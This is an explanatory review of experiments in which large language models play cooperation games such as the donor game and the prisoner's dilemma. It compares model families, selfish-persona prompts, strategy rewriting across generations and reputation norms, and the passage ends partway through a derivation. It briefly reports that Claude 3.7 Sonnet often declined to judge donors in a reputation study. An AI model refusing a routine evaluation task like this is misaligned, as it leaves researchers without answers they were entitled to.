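# How language-model families differ in cooperation and in resistance to selfish prompting

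## Which games, models and instructions are being compared?

Companies increasingly sell large language models (LLMs), which are programs that produce text, as agents that book, buy, negotiate or write code for a user with little supervision. When many agents share a limited resource, such as a road network or an online service, each can serve its own user better by taking more than its share, but everyone ends up worse off if they all do. Researchers study this problem by having LLMs play the games that economists and biologists use to study cooperation. The models are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and xAI's Grok. They do not all play alike, but researchers disagree about how large and how stable the differences are. It is also unclear how much of a model's cooperation survives an instruction to be selfish, or how far the developers' training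 explains it.

### The games and their payoffs

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains by defecting (keeping the benefit and leaving the cost to others), though all do better if all cooperate. The smallest example has two players who each decide whether to help the other. Helping costs the helper an amount c and gives the other player a larger amount b. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* gives the payoffs in general form; with b = 3 and c = 1 they come to this:

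| | B helps | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A helps | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| A refuses | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B helps, A earns 3 by refusing and 2 by helping. If B refuses, A earns 0 by refusing and loses 1 by helping. So A does better to refuse whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both players reason correctly, they both refuse and earn 0, when they could have earned 2 each by helping.

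This is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone, with T > R > P > S. Repeated versions usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players can't do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, had GPT-3.5 play six rounds with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0 dollars. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, presented the game as a criminal interrogation lasting ten rounds, with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 instead of earnings. A player who cares only about the payoff has no reason to cooperate in a one-shot game, but over several rounds each move can change what the partner does later. The usual score is the cooperation rate,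 the share of decisions in which an agent cooperates.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each of n players has one unit per round to keep or contribute. The contributions are multiplied by k and split equally among all players, including those who kept their unit. A player's payoff is therefore k/n times the number of contributors, plus 1 if the player kept the unit. With six players and k = 2, everyone earns 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. If half contribute, the contributors earn 1 and the free riders 2. Players are tempted to keep their unit because contributing it returns only a third of a unit to them. Willis and colleagues also ran a threshold version, the collective risk dilemma, in which everyone receives the benefit if at least half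 the group contributes, and any contribution beyond that adds nothing.

A common-pool resource game adds a shared stock that the players can deplete. Under the rules of Willis and colleagues, with four players and a full stock of 16, a restrained player harvests 2 units in the first round and an intensive player harvests 4. The remaining stock, S, then grows by 2S(1 − S/16), up to a ceiling of 16. If all four players are restrained, 8 units remain and grow back to 16, so each player can collect 2 units in every one of the 20 rounds. If all four harvest intensively, each gets 4 units in the first round and nothing in the other 19. If two are restrained and two are intensive, the next round starts with a stock of 10, so the stock is depleted more slowly.

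In the donor game, only one member of each pair makes a decision. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave every agent 10 units and paired agents at random. The donor gives up any amount it likes, and the recipient receives double that amount. No two agents meet twice, so the recipient cannot return the favor. In a variant with costly punishment, the donor may spend x units to take 2x away from the recipient. Vallinder and Hughes ran both versions over successive generations, with new agents reading the strategies of the previous generation's winners.

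### Reciprocity, reputation and the last round

Direct reciprocity means helping someone who can later return the help. In its best-known strategy, tit for tat, a player cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. According to Nowak's *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), direct reciprocity can work only if the chance w that the same two players meet again exceeds c/b. With the payoffs in the table above, that chance must be better than one in three.

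In theory, a known final round undermines this. If both players know that round ten is the last, both defect in it because nothing comes after it. Nothing they do in round nine can then change round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, makes the demanding assumption that each player expects the other to reason the same way, even after seeing the other cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry mentions early informal experiments by Howard Raiffa in which neither tutored nor untutored people played as the argument predicts.

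Experiments differ in whether they tell the agents how many rounds there will be. Vallinder and Hughes did not tell them. Han and colleagues announced that there would be ten. Willis and colleagues included the number in the rules, and nearly all the selfish strategies that their models wrote defect in the final round. A model that defects in an announced last round may only be applying a textbook argument, so that one move is weak evidence of its general disposition.

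Indirect reciprocity means helping someone because of how they treated others. The return comes from a third party, so cooperation rests on reputation. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled reputation as an image score: a donor's score rises by one when it helps and falls by one when it refuses. Discriminating donors help only recipients whose score is high enough. In a simplified version with two scores, good and bad, Nowak and Sigmund showed that cooperation can be stable only if

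qb > c,

where q is the probability of knowing the other player's score. Roughly, a refusal saves c now, and it costs b later only if the next donor knows about it. If too few donors know, refusing pays. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since there must also be enough rounds and enough discriminators to begin with.

When donations double, the recipient gains twice what the donor gives up (b = 2c), so donors must know the recipient's reputation more than half the time (q > 1/2) for reputation to sustain cooperation. Vallinder and Hughes showed donors the recipient's latest donation in every round after the first, so reputation had a fair chance of working in their experiment. Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations where about ten bystanders saw each interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average in groups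 of 20, and 18% in groups of 100.

Under image scoring, a donor who refuses to help a bad player also loses score, a flaw that Nowak and Sigmund acknowledged. Suppose A refuses B because B has refused everybody. The next donor, C, sees only that A refused someone, and so refuses A, even though A's refusal served the group. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) describes this dilemma, in which withholding help harms the donor's own reputation but giving to defectors erodes cooperation. Helping everyone doesn't solve the problem, because defectors can easily exploit a population that drifts towards unconditional helpers.

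The remedy is justified punishment, under which a good donor who refuses a bad recipient keeps a good reputation. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* traces the theory from image scoring to eight norms that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified as able to sustain cooperation even when players sometimes fail to give help they intended to give. Image scoring breaks down under such errors. Vallinder and Hughes note that all eight norms include justified punishment. To apply it, a donor needs to know what the recipient did and what sort of player the recipient did it to, which is called second-order information. Vallinder and Hughes therefore showed donors what the recipient last gave, what the player who received it had given before, and so on for up to three rounds.

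### Families, tiers and versions

A model family is all the models that one developer releases under one name. Models in a family differ by version (roughly the release number) and by tier (size and price, from small and cheap up to the flagship). In "Claude Haiku 4.5", Claude is the family, Haiku is the small tier and 4.5 is the version. Google's Flash-Lite and OpenAI's Mini and Nano are also cheap tiers.

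A finding about one model applies to that version, and a claim about its family needs evidence from several versions and tiers. This is easily lost when a headline result has "Claude" beating "Gemini". Vallinder and Hughes compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, but one run of their experiment cost $10.21 with the Claude model and $0.09 with the Gemini one, so they were comparing price brackets as well as families. Willis and colleagues call Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini state-of-the-art, but all three are small models. Han and colleagues tested Grok 4.20 and Qwen3 235B-A22B alongside three models from the cheap tiers: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. As of October 2026, none of these is its developer's strongest model.

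All three of those studies use self-play in their main games, meaning that copies of one model play each other. Cross-play, in which different models play each other, is a separate test, and a model that does well in self-play may do badly in it.

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. Some of that writing is about games like these, and Vallinder and Hughes warn that a particular game may be more heavily represented in one model's training data than in another's. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves by fine-tuning it on example answers, training it towards answers that human raters prefer and, in many newer models, using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. Post-training can encourage both consideration for other people and doing what the user asks, and these conflict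 when the model is instructed to be selfish.

"Base model" often means a model before post-training, but Vallinder and Hughes use it for the finished model that drives an agent. "Pretrained model" is therefore a clearer name for a model before post-training.

### What the agents are told

The simplest prompt gives only the rules and the payoffs. Few experiments use a prompt this bare, even for a control group. Phelps and Russell gave their control players a neutral role, either blank or a line such as "You are a helpful assistant", but told them to pursue the same selfish goal as every other player, which was to earn as much money as possible.

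Vallinder and Hughes told agents to finish with as many units as possible and added that the best-performing half would survive. This is a selfish prompt because it puts the agent's own payoff first, but it does not ask for stinginess. A generous agent may finish with more units if others reward generosity. An agent could therefore cooperate under this prompt out of kindness or as a good strategy, and we cannot tell which from the cooperation rate alone.

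Han and colleagues assigned personas by adding one line, "You are selfish" or its cooperative counterpart, to a prompt that already asked each agent to minimise its own penalty. The line changed the agent's character but not its goal, and neither agent learned the other's persona. Phelps and Russell wrote fuller selfish characters, including a cunning strategist and a shrewd businessperson. Those descriptions mix self-interest with competence, and a shrewd player of a repeated game might well decide to cooperate.

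Willis and colleagues asked each model to design a strategy that was selfish, self-interested, individualistic or opportunistic, and then had the same model turn its description into computer code. The code plays the game, and the model makes no further decisions. The result shows what the model takes selfish play to be when told to produce it, not whether the model would exploit a partner when choosing move by move.

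### Two measures of resistance

Resistance to selfish prompting is how much a model still cooperates when it is instructed to be selfish. The direct measure is the cooperation rate under the selfish prompt. A second measure, which Han and colleagues call the persona effect, is the cooperation rate under a cooperative persona minus the rate under a selfish one. A small persona effect does not necessarily indicate strong resistance, because a model that rarely cooperates under either persona also has a small effect.

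| Invented model | Rate with cooperative persona | Rate with selfish persona | Persona effect (points) | Plausible reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 95% | 91% | +4 | Steady kindness |
| W | 6% | 3% | +3 | Steady defection |
| X | 52% | 50% | +2 | Indifference to the prompt |
| Y | 90% | 15% | +75 | Obedience |
| Z | 30% | 75% | −45 | A response in the wrong direction |

Models V, W and X have almost the same persona effect but behave very differently, and only their cooperation rates under the selfish persona show the difference. Model X might be copying its partner's last move or choosing more or less at random, with the persona making no difference in either case.

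The direct measure can also mislead. The other column shows that the word "selfish" raised Model Z's cooperation, but its 75% cooperation rate under the selfish persona, taken alone, looks like solid resistance. Such reversals do occur. Han and colleagues report positive, negative and near-zero persona effects among their five models.

Even the two figures together can't show whether a selfish prompt lowered a model's cooperation if the experiment has no run without a persona. Han and colleagues had no such run, because they gave every agent either a cooperative or a selfish persona. If a model cooperates 20 points more with the cooperative persona, that persona may have raised its cooperation, or the selfish one may have lowered it. Only the second would count as giving way to a selfish prompt.

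## What happens when generations of one model play the donor game?

In December 2024, Vallinder and Hughes reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents tended to grow more generous over ten generations of the donor game. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little, and GPT-4o agents began stingy and became slightly stingier. Researchers were still comparing their own results with that ranking in 2026. The gap between the models is much larger in units than in the share that agents gave away. It is unclear why Claude's agents grew more generous. Generous strategies may have spread because the agents using them scored higher, or Claude may make a strategy more generous whenever it rewrites one.

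### How strategies pass from one generation to the next

Each run begins with 12 agents that all use the same model. Before play, the model reasons briefly about what would succeed and then writes a one-sentence strategy for each agent. The temperature setting controls how random the model's word choices are. Vallinder and Hughes set it to 0.8, so the strategies differ even though all the agents read the same rules.

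The agents then play 12 rounds, alternating between donor and recipient. The donor sees its own strategy, both players' holdings and the chain of up to three past donations, which Vallinder and Hughes call the trace. There is no trace in the first round, so the donor relies only on its strategy.

After the last round, the six richest agents survive and keep their strategies. The model then writes strategies for six new agents. Its prompt includes the survivors' strategies and final scores, presented as advice from the best-performing half, and an instruction to modify that advice. The new group of 12 starts again with 10 units each. Vallinder and Hughes ran this for ten generations, five times per model. The model never changed during a run, so one generation could learn from another only through the short written strategies.

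Selecting the richest half can be unfair, because agents that receive in the last round have an advantage over those that give. If everyone always gives half, the last recipients finish with 577 units each and the last donors with 211. Vallinder and Hughes therefore had each generation play the game twice, so that every agent received in the last round of one game, and ranked agents by their average score.

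The rule that no two agents meet twice can't have held exactly, since each agent plays 12 rounds and has only 11 possible partners. Alternating roles cut its possible partners to six, because agents that give in odd rounds meet only agents that give in even rounds, so some pairs must have met again with their roles reversed. These repeat meetings probably matter little, because the prompt gave donors no record of their own earlier meetings and so left them little chance to repay a particular partner.

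### Why final resources exaggerate the differences

Vallinder and Hughes measured cooperation by the average number of units that agents held after the last round. The maximum is 30,720, which agents reach if every donor gives everything. A donor and a recipient start with 10 units each. When the donor gives all 10, the recipient gets 20 and holds 30, while the donor holds 0. In the next round, the agents with 30 units are the donors, and they give everything to agents with nothing, who end up with 60. Each of the 11 rounds after the first doubles the total, so two agents finish with a combined 30 × 2¹¹ = 61,440 units, or 30,720 each on average.

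The same reasoning works for any fixed share d. Let D be the holdings of an agent about to give and R the holdings of an agent about to receive. After the round, the donor has (1 − d)D and the recipient has R + 2dD. The roles then swap:

next D = R + 2dD

next R = (1 − d)D

Starting from D = R = 10 and applying this 12 times gives the following averages.

| Share that everyone always gives | Average units after 12 rounds |
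|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 60% | 931 |
| 70% | 2,240 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Donations compound because a richer recipient has more to give in the next round. Raising everyone's donations from 70% to 80% more than doubles the final average.

Vallinder and Hughes plot the individual runs on vertical scales that go up to 6,000 units for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 600 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 40 for GPT-4o. Agents that all gave a fixed share would reach those levels by giving about 81%, 55% and 21%. The 150-fold difference between the largest and smallest scales therefore corresponds to roughly a fourfold difference in giving, which is still large and is a more sensible figure for comparing the models' generosity. The conversion is rough because real agents varied their donations.

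### What the three models did

Nathan Labenz interviewed both researchers in early 2025 for *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He summarized the results as 3,000 to 5,000 units for Claude, a couple of hundred for Gemini and almost no growth for GPT-4o. Hughes said in the interview that he had half expected the models to behave alike, because their developers compete on the same benchmarks.

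The averages hide large differences between runs. Several Gemini runs improved for some generations and then collapsed. All five GPT-4o runs declined, although they started so low that the loss in units was tiny. Claude's runs diverged widely in the later generations, and two of the five never established cooperation.

In each model's best run, the average share given rose by 4.35% per generation with Claude and 1.23% with Gemini, and fell by 1.65% with GPT-4o. These are probably proportional changes rather than percentage points. If the Claude run began with agents giving 54%, the highest opening figure Vallinder and Hughes report for any Claude run, nine proportional increases of 4.35% would bring giving to about 79%. Agents would then finish with roughly 5,000 units, which fits on the chart. Nine increases of 4.35 percentage points would bring giving to 93%, and agents would finish with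 more than 13,000 units, far above the chart's range. On the proportional reading, giving ended about 12% higher than it began in Gemini's best run and about 14% lower in GPT-4o's.

Small differences between written strategies can have large effects. Two first-generation agents, using the same Claude model and the same prompt, both planned to open by donating 40%. One planned to then give the average of the donations in the trace. If all 12 agents followed that rule, they would give 40% in every round and finish with 172 units on average. The other planned to add 10% to the average each time. If that means 10 percentage points, a population following this rule would reach donations of 99% by the last round and finish with about 2,500 units.

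By the tenth generation, Claude's strategies had become elaborate. One that Vallinder and Hughes picked at random starts by donating 62%, then gives a weighted average of the trace plus 19%, up to a maximum of 89%. It gives much less to a recipient whose last donation was below 24%. It also includes a bonus for the final 14% of rounds, which never applies because the agents don't know how many rounds there are. If every agent follows this strategy, donations climb to the 89% maximum within a few rounds.

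GPT-4o's strategies also became more detailed, but the added rules kept donations low. The tenth-generation example starts by donating 6%. It raises donations by 7% if anyone in the trace gave more than 50%, lowers them by 4% if anyone gave less than 25%, and keeps them between 6% and 42%. If every agent uses this strategy, the 42% cap prevents anyone from passing the 50% threshold for an increase, so everyone stays at 6% and finishes with about 14 units.

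Gemini's strategies are harder to analyse because they rarely include numbers. They describe a "moderate" donation adjusted for the recipient's behavior. They also changed less between the first and tenth generations than the other two models' strategies did.

### The Claude runs that failed

The first generation gave 44% and 47% on average in the two failed Claude runs, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society ends in mutual defection if its initial cooperation is below some threshold.

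The pattern fits, but five runs are weak evidence. If opening donations had nothing to do with success, the two lowest would still belong to the two failures one time in ten. The opening differences are also small. Constant giving of 47% produces 306 units and constant giving of 50% produces 394, so the gaps of thousands of units between these runs must have arisen in later generations. A threshold could explain those gaps if strategies just above it tend to raise donations and strategies just below it tend to lower them. Vallinder and Hughes ran Claude ten more times with the same settings, but they cite opening donations from only the original five runs as evidence for a threshold.

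"Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents" concludes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "reliably generates cooperative communities". That claim is too strong, because three successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. There is better evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperates more than GPT-4o, whose cooperation declined in every run.

### Punishment and other changes to the rules

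In the version with costly punishment, the prompt also warns agents that others may punish them. Claude's average resources rose, and more of its runs improved over the generations. GPT-4o changed little. Gemini's resources fell sharply, which Vallinder and Hughes attribute to too much punishment. Each unit an agent spends on punishment takes two from the recipient, so the group loses three, and units lost early can't be donated and doubled later.

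Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%. Each model had 7,200 encounters (five runs of ten generations, with six pairs playing 12 rounds twice over), so Gemini agents punished about 1,030 times, GPT-4o agents about 120 times and Claude agents about four times.

Vallinder and Hughes say that Claude can use costly punishment to reach higher scores. But agents punished only about four times in 7,200 encounters, so the punishments themselves can't have raised scores much. The warning about punishment in the prompt may have deterred agents from giving too little. Or, because Claude's runs vary so much, the five runs with the option to punish may have scored higher than the five without it by chance. Running Claude with the warning but without the option to punish would help to separate these explanations.

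Vallinder and Hughes also changed the multiplier. When donations were worth 1.5 or 3 times what the donor gave up, Claude's cooperation still rose over the generations, Gemini's barely moved and GPT-4o's fell. This consistency is reassuring because changing the multiplier drastically changes the game. By the same derivation as before, the highest possible average is about 1,080 units with a multiplier of 1.5 and about 3.5 million with 3.

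Shortening the trace had a larger effect. When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, Claude's improvement was weaker and Gemini's disappeared, so agents of both models evidently made some use of the earlier donations. They may have used them to judge whether a refusal was justified, or just to estimate how generous the population was. Hughes said in the interview that preliminary tests found no sign that Claude distinguished justified refusals from unjustified ones.

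The prompt can also change the level of cooperation. Vallinder told The Cognitive Revolution that the models cooperated when he explicitly instructed them to, but that gentler reminders, such as that others would return cooperation, did surprisingly little for GPT-4o. Giving every agent the personality he thought most favorable to cooperation had a very strong effect on GPT-4o, but he never saw its cooperation improve from one generation to the next. These informal tests suggest that it is easier to change how much a model gives than whether its giving rises or falls over generations.

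### Did generous agents win, or did Claude make the strategies more generous?

Claude's first generation donated more than GPT-4o's, and later donors may have responded in kind, but this can't fully explain Claude's result. In the best runs, Claude's first generation did not give much more than Gemini's, yet Gemini's agents did not go on to improve in the same way. A generous start may still be necessary, and the failed Claude runs are weak evidence that it is.

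Another possibility is that generous Claude agents did better than stingy ones and so survived more often. A working reputation system should produce this result, but it is hard to achieve. Suppose 11 agents always give half to everyone and one agent never gives anything. The 11 finish with about 394 units on average. The free rider collects the same donations and keeps everything, so it finishes with about 780 (ignoring the knock-on losses to the agents it refuses). Selecting the richest half then favors the free rider. Generous agents can survive only if donors give noticeably less to agents that have been stingy.

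Claude's tenth-generation rule does this in part. It deters outright free riding but leaves moderate stinginess profitable. In a population that gives 89% under that rule, an agent that never gives would receive donations of only 25% and, by a rough calculation, finish with little more than half as much as the others. But an agent that always gives 30% would still receive about 63% and finish slightly ahead of the others, because it keeps so much more of what it gets. This rule is only one agent's strategy, and the agents around it followed different ones.

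The survival figures show the same pattern. In six of the ten generations of Claude's best run, the survivors had given more than the agents that dropped out. This happened in only two generations of GPT-4o's best run. A fair coin gives at least six heads in ten tosses about 38% of the time, so Claude's result is weak evidence that selection favored generosity. GPT-4o's result is better evidence that selection worked against generosity. Vallinder and Hughes call the effect quite weak.

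The remaining possible explanation is how each model rewrites strategies. Every generation, the model reads six strategies and writes six modified ones. If Claude tends to raise the donation slightly whenever it modifies a strategy, donations will rise over the generations even if the survivors are no more generous than anyone else. If GPT-4o tends to make strategies more cautious, its donations will fall. Vallinder and Hughes suggest this possibility and say their data are consistent with it. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were less generous.

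Small biases of this kind could have a large effect. As the two first-generation Claude strategies showed, adding 10 points to an average can raise a population's final resources about fifteenfold. Repeated rewriting can also produce drift that no single rewrite would reveal. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tests for this drift in chains of models that each pass a text to the next, without selection, and examines whether different starting texts end up with the same properties.

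Even if rewriting explains the difference between Claude and GPT-4o, populations of Claude agents still became more generous under these conditions. But the explanation affects how a stingy newcomer would fare among them. If selection made the agents more generous, they had built norms that rewarded generosity, and the newcomer should do badly. If rewriting did, their generosity might only reflect a habit in how they revise strategies, and the newcomer could exploit it.

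Vallinder tried one mixed population, which he described to The Cognitive Revolution. It began with four agents of each model, and each later generation added two new agents of each. Scores were only slightly higher than in a population of only GPT-4o agents, and they declined a little over time. He thought the GPT-4o agents profited at first from the generosity of the others, who then noticed and gave less. If so, the others could protect themselves but not sustain cooperation. He expected one or two GPT-4o agents to do badly in an established Claude society, but had not tested this.

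### A control without selection

An experiment can separate the effects of selection and rewriting by removing selection and keeping the rewriting. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) included such a control in a different experiment, partly because Vallinder and Hughes's design lacked one.

Their populations had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, so they had to be right at least four times in five to avoid losing money. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged an agent one unit for every token (a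 word or piece of a word) it produced. When an agent went bankrupt, Claude rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents, and a new agent with the rewritten prompt replaced the bankrupt one.

In the neutral condition there was no money and no bankruptcy. Each round, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two agents at random and replaced them with new agents, whose prompts were rewritten from those of other randomly chosen agents. Success therefore had no influence on which prompts spread, so any consistent change in this condition must come from the rewriting or from chance. They ran each condition ten times.

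| Condition | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral, no selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the neutral condition, which had no selection, accuracy rose by 29 points, about half the 57-point rise in the market with fines. The 29-point rise was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran (p = 0.117, against 0.039 before the correction). They conclude that they can't rule out a bias in the rewriting. With only ten runs, the lack of significance falls far short of showing that there was no bias.

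Comparison with the neutral condition helps separate the effects of selection from drift. Accuracy ended significantly higher in the market with fines than in the neutral condition, so selection had an effect beyond any drift. The evidence is even clearer in the market that charged for tokens. Agents there became less accurate and wrote less, while the neutral agents became more accurate and wrote more, so selection must have overcome whatever bias the rewriting had. Only the increase in token use in the market with fines could not be attributed to selection, because most of the same increase also occurred in the neutral condition.

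Without the neutral condition, a reader would have attributed the entire rise from 37% to 94% to competition. Vallinder and Hughes's rising donations could be misread in the same way. This does not show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a bias towards generosity, because Pilgrim and colleagues tested a later Claude model on prompts about arithmetic. A model that tends to add "work step by step" to a prompt might not also tend to add 10 points to a donation.

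The same control would be easy to add to the donor game. The agents would play as before, but the experimenter would pick the six survivors at random and compare the result with the normal version. If donations rose just as fast, selection would not be the cause.

The result would need careful interpretation, because donor-game agents have much more information than the agents in the market did. Pilgrim and colleagues told neither their agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts about the payments. In the donor game, the model receives the rules, the goal and the survivors' scores before it writes a new strategy. It might raise donations because it has correctly inferred that a generous population gets richer. In a run without selection, this deliberate improvement would look the same as blind bias. Vallinder and Hughes suggest another test, comparing the strategies of new agents against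 a fixed background population. Hiding the scores from the model, or giving it false ones, would also help show whether it was learning from success or just editing in its usual direction.

### Later models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with models released in 2025 or 2026, so the ranking of Claude over Gemini over GPT in the generational donor game still rests on three models from 2024. This is surprising because repeating the experiment would take little work. Vallinder and Hughes released their code, and in early 2025 Hughes invited listeners of The Cognitive Revolution to change the API key (the string of characters that gives a program access to a model) and run other models.

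Related experiments use newer models, but they also change the game. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses a similar donation game with public gossip. Willis and colleagues let populations choose among selfish and collective strategies in games with larger groups, and the selfish strategies tended to take over.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) comes closest to challenging the donor game results. It reports on four newer models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with evolving populations. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative, the reverse of GPT-4o's position in the donor game. The paper suggests that a model's cooperation depends on its generation as well as its developer. That may be right, but a repeated prisoner's dilemma tests direct reciprocity while the donor game tests indirect reciprocity, and a model could be good at one and poor at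 the other.

GPT-4o's level of cooperation depends heavily on the setting. In the donor game, its agents ended up giving almost nothing to one another. But in *CoopEval* (2026), which compares several models across social dilemmas, it was among the more cooperative agents. As the populations in that study adapted, less cooperative agents drove it out and everyone's payoffs fell.

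## How do the families judge reputations and use gossip?

Whether reputation can sustain cooperation depends largely on how observers judge a donor who refuses to help someone with a bad reputation. Theorists call a rule for judging donors a social norm. The four norms below differ only in how observers judge a donor when the recipient has a bad reputation.

| Norm | Donor helps a good recipient | Donor refuses a good recipient | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
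|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Only image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation. It gives a perfect score to players who help everyone, so, as Vallinder and Hughes note, it does nothing to stop a drift towards unconditional helping. Under simple standing, a donor can refuse to help a recipient with a bad reputation and still be judged good. Under stern judging, the donor must refuse or be judged bad. Under shunning, a donor who meets such a recipient gets a bad reputation whether or not they help.

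### Which norm does each model use?

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested how 21 models judge reputations. A typical prompt names two people, gives the model's earlier opinion of one of them (good or bad), and describes the other, the donor, helping or not helping that person. The model must then call the donor "good" or "bad". Five wordings, nine situations and 240 ordered pairs of names gave 10,800 prompts for each column of the table above, or 43,200 in total. A model's norm is the share of "good" answers it gave in each column.

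Nearly all the models approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing to help them. The main exception was Llama 2 7B, which approved of almost everyone. The models differed much more about bad recipients. The table gives the results for 12 models to the nearest percent, but the gaps below it are based on the unrounded figures.

| Model | Approves of refusing a good recipient | Approves of helping a bad recipient | Approves of refusing a bad recipient | Closest norm |
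|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 100% | 31% | Image scoring |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 100% | 69% | Simple standing |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 96% | 14% | Image scoring |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 100% | 62% | Simple standing |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3% | 62% | 70% | None clearly |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25% | 97% | 73% | Simple standing |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 61% | 1% | Image scoring or shunning |
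| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 27% | 83% | Stern judging |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 6% | 100% | 30% | Image scoring |
| Grok 2 | 0% | 72% | 51% | None clearly |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14% | 100% | 30% | Image scoring |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3% | 84% | 68% | Simple standing, loosely |

Models from the same family can fall in different rows of the table of norms, so there is no single Claude norm or Llama norm. Pires and colleagues do see a trend in most families from image scoring towards simple standing as models get newer and larger. The GPT and Claude figures fit this trend, but the models in both comparisons differ in more than version. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small-tier model, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet is from a larger tier.

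Leniency also explains part of the apparent trend. GPT-4o approves of refusing bad recipients more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo does, but it also approves more often of refusing good ones. The gap between those two approval rates is a better measure of whether a model takes the recipient's reputation into account. It grew from 28 to 49 percentage points between the GPT models and from 13 to 48 between the Claude models, but shrank from 67 to 48 between the Gemini models.

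The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet needs extra caution because the model often declined to judge, especially when the donor had not helped. Pires and colleagues dropped those answers, so its norm is based only on the cases it judged.

Pires and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so an approval rate of 50% mostly reflects differences between prompts, not random answers. On average, the models were almost 40% less likely to excuse refusing to help a recipient with a bad reputation when the prompt specified the help and its cost than when it left both vague. Changing the names to suggest another gender or region shifted the averages by up to almost 10%.

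Newer models don't clearly continue the trend. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in a three-person public goods game, using neutral letters in place of "cooperate" and "defect". Given only the rules and the reputations, both models tended to approve of contributing and disapprove of withholding, which is close to image scoring.

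The group setting may explain some of this, because a player who withholds to punish one bad partner also hurts the good one. But the models judged this way across almost all combinations of reputations. When Wei and colleagues added background on how norms sustain cooperation, the models became more willing to approve of withholding from two bad partners. They still approved only occasionally when just one partner was bad, the case in which Wei and colleagues' theory requires good players to withhold.

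### Public and private reputations

To test how these norms would affect a society, Pires and colleagues simulated 100 players in a donation game where the benefit is five times the cost. Each player always helps, never helps, or helps only recipients it considers good, and players tend to copy strategies that earn more. All players adopt the same language model's judgments of donors. The players stand in for people, so a high score means that a model's judgments would support cooperation among people, not that agents built on that model would cooperate.

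When reputations are public, everyone holds the same opinion of each player, and players help in about 96% of encounters under norms near stern judging, 75% near simple standing, 51% near image scoring and 24% near shunning. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model whose norm came close to the maximum rate of helping. GPT-4o's norm led to less helping than expected for one so near simple standing, because GPT-4o often approves of donors who refuse to help people with good reputations.

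When reputations are private, each player forms its own opinions, and cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm drops to nearly zero. A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose that everyone helps only people they consider good, and let r be the chance that one player thinks well of another. Under stern judging, an observer approves of a donor when the two agree about the recipient. If they disagree, the observer disapproves whether the donor helps or not. After each round of judgments, then,

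next r = r² + (1 − r)².

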